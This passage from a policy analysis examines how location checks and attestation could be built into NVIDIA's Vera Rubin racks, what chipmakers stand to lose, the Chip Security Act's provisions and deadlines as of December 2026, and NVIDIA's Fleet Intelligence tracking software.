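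In that position, the guarantee processor would cover about 11% of the tray's network capacity and none of the NVLink traffic. The BlueField-4 carries up to 800 gigabits per second to the outside network, and each of the eight ConnectX-9 network cards in the same tray carries the same amount between servers. To cover the remaining traffic, the developer would need NVIDIA's cooperation or a way to replace the other cards too.

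An enclosure maker would also have to keep up with NVIDIA's designs. A Rubin accelerator can draw up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, so an enclosure built to cool one generation might let the next overheat. Without early access to NVIDIA's plans, the enclosure would probably arrive well after the accelerators it was supposed to protect.

### What the companies could lose

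Chip designers compete on speed, and link encryption already slows training by 10% or more. Memory makers have little speed to spare either. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA wanted 22 terabytes per second from Rubin's high-bandwidth memory, which requires running it well above the industry standard. They expect the first shipments to reach only about 20. A supplier struggling to meet that target is unlikely to voluntarily add encryption or checking logic that could slow the memory further.

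Convenience can also conflict with security. Unlike the previous rack, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack holds the CPU's memory in sockets. This makes faulty memory easier to replace, but probably also easier for an owner to reach.

A company that can locate its chips may become responsible for what it finds. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. If NVIDIA detected a missing chip and did nothing, it could be asked why. It would also have to investigate false alarms.

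Chipmakers could also lose foreign sales, because buyers may suspect that a chip that reports to a US regulator can do more than report. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and in August it published a statement against building them in.

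CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the US bill, quotes NVIDIA's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" and agrees with it, arguing that a location check needs none of the three.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* takes the opposite view and compares the bill with the Clipper chip. In the 1990s the US government promoted this encryption chip, which had a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

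The comparison seems weak for a location check, in which the accelerator signs a random number and gives nobody access to its data. The firmware that answers the request could still contain a flaw, but the accelerator already has firmware that signs attestation reports. The comparison is stronger for licensing, because a regulator could stop a customer's chips from working by withholding licences. NVIDIA would probably find chips with location checks much easier to sell abroad than chips that need licences.

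NVIDIA now has less to lose in China. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it earned $2.4 billion in the last quarter from less advanced chips. Buyers in other countries could also worry about US control. An open guarantee processor that several governments had inspected might reassure them more than closed firmware signed by NVIDIA.

### One designer for the whole rack

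Full attestation is easier to coordinate when one company designs most of the parts. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and 36 NVSwitch chips. Going by the modules in each tray, it also has 144 ConnectX-9 cards and 18 BlueField-4 cards in NVIDIA's standard design. NVIDIA designed all 306, so it could give them a common identity system without negotiating with rivals.

Other changes also help. The ConnectX-9 can switch PCIe traffic, which Broadcom chips do in the DGX B200. NVIDIA offers the rack in one configuration instead of the GB200 generation's two, which should reduce the number of reference values. To speed up assembly, NVIDIA also replaced the cables inside the compute tray with direct connections between circuit boards, which leaves an owner fewer cables to rearrange.

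The rack still has parts from other companies, such as Aspeed's BMC chip on the BlueField-4 card. When a cloud company replaces that card, the verifier needs reference values for the new one, and the new card's supplier may be the cloud company that the scheme is checking.

Having one designer also makes the evidence less independent. If a switch and an accelerator come from different companies, the switch's report could expose a false report from the accelerator. If NVIDIA signs the firmware for both, someone who gained control of its signing system could make the two reports agree. Attesting 306 parts would then provide much less assurance than if their reports were independent.

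A US regulator might accept this reliance on NVIDIA, but China probably wouldn't accept it in a treaty. A verifier also needs to cover other designs, since AMD, Amazon and Google have their own rack-scale systems.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Legislation could make companies act when customers won't pay them to. The Chip Security Act has support from both parties. FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill, lists Republican Bill Huizenga as lead House sponsor, Democrat Bill Foster as House co-lead, and Republican Tom Cotton as lead on the Senate version.

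The bill has become more flexible about the method. A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required a mechanism "that permits location verification". By June 28, 2026, when Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the bill as an addition to the House defence bill, companies could satisfy it in several ways:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
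- regular statements from a US company, or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed location checks using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

A US company that relies on its own statements must keep secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. Commerce could also require different methods for different regions or companies.

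The table shows the deadlines in the June text and the latest dates they would allow if the bill became law on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | One year | December 31, 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 31, 2028 |
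| Stronger mechanisms based on that assessment, if Commerce wants them | Two years after the assessment | December 31, 2030 |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) says the original bill gave 180 days for the first requirements and suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines that followed. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them.

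In the March version that Rehman quotes, the final rule had to require reports to Commerce whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but in the June text the rule "may include" that requirement. The change matters because a location check relies on a penalty for missing answers. The bill also allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user.

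Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures, including this bill, to the annual defence bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include them, and Congress expected to release the package within days. The final wording could still differ from the June text.

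### What the bill leaves undecided

The June text does not specify which components a scheme must trust. It describes acceptable results and methods but does not mention roots of trust, BMCs or reference values. Its "attestations" are statements by companies about their inventory, not signed measurements from components.

The method chosen would determine what must be trusted. An audit relies on inspectors and a way to identify the chips. A company's statement relies on the company's records and its control of the site. A timed check relies on the landmark and whichever part signs the reply. Under the bill, the accelerator could sign the reply, as could software on the CPU if Commerce considered that software secure enough.

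The text excludes CPUs and network switch chips from its definition of covered chips. This limits which products need a security mechanism, but it doesn't prevent the mechanism on a covered server from relying on that server's CPU.

Other limits in the bill favour modest changes over new hardware. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, restrict where a chip can operate, or demand physical changes for location checks. The June wording on kill switches seems weaker than the explicit ban CAIS Action Fund calls it, because it may still leave Commerce free to require kill switches under other powers.

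The bill also does not cover chips inside the United States, and it does not require factories that only make chips designed by other companies to add security mechanisms. It could support a location scheme for exports, but it would not license domestic accelerators or limit the size of training runs.

The later assessment is more relevant to trust, since Commerce would have to study how someone could tamper with each mechanism, what tampering at scale would cost, and whether the mechanism would slow the chip or create new vulnerabilities. Commerce's first report could also recommend looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms, which would give designers a commercial reason to exceed the minimum. But Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

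### How the industry responded

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a November report by MIT Technology Review that cast doubt on this objection. Foster told the magazine that when he discussed technical measures with NVIDIA's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

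Foster added that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as practical. The association speaks for many companies, and some may have less suitable hardware than NVIDIA. But the bill lets companies use audits, which need no new chip technology, so it is hard to defend calling the June text as a whole "infeasible".

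Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that businesses that track international shipments of sensitive technology support the bill. They would presumably gain customers if the Commerce Department required better inventories.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would move US policy from detecting diverted chips to disabling them. Accelerator designers would also have to build much more, including storage for licence records that an owner can't roll back.

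### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that could meet part of the bill's requirements. It introduced the software in 2025 to help customers monitor their accelerators across data centres. In a statement on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA described it as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the US export-control agency. The software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

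The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It had been optional, but NVIDIA said it would require it for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that buy accelerators and rent out their computing power. The statement did not extend the requirement to other customers.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server telemetry (operating data the server collects about itself) and communication delays. If the telemetry comes from ordinary software on the CPU, an owner could alter it before sending it to NVIDIA.

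Signatures from the accelerator would make the evidence stronger. Nertney and Gilson describe Fleet Intelligence as an extension of the attestation methods developed for confidential computing, which suggests the accelerator at least signs its identity. It is unclear whether it also signs each timed reply. If it doesn't, Fleet Intelligence relies on the CPU for location. Either way, a regulator that used the results would also have to trust NVIDIA to process them honestly.

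NVIDIA can enforce the requirement through its control of supply. According to a November headline from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that NVIDIA asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating accelerators, and can take them back if a data centre runs late.

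A neocloud that wants next year's accelerators has a good reason to keep Fleet Intelligence running, but a smuggler who never expects to deal with NVIDIA again can leave it off. NVIDIA could notice missing reports by comparing the ones it receives with its sales records, but someone would then have to find out where the accelerators went. The company says it will continue to check customers' sites in person.
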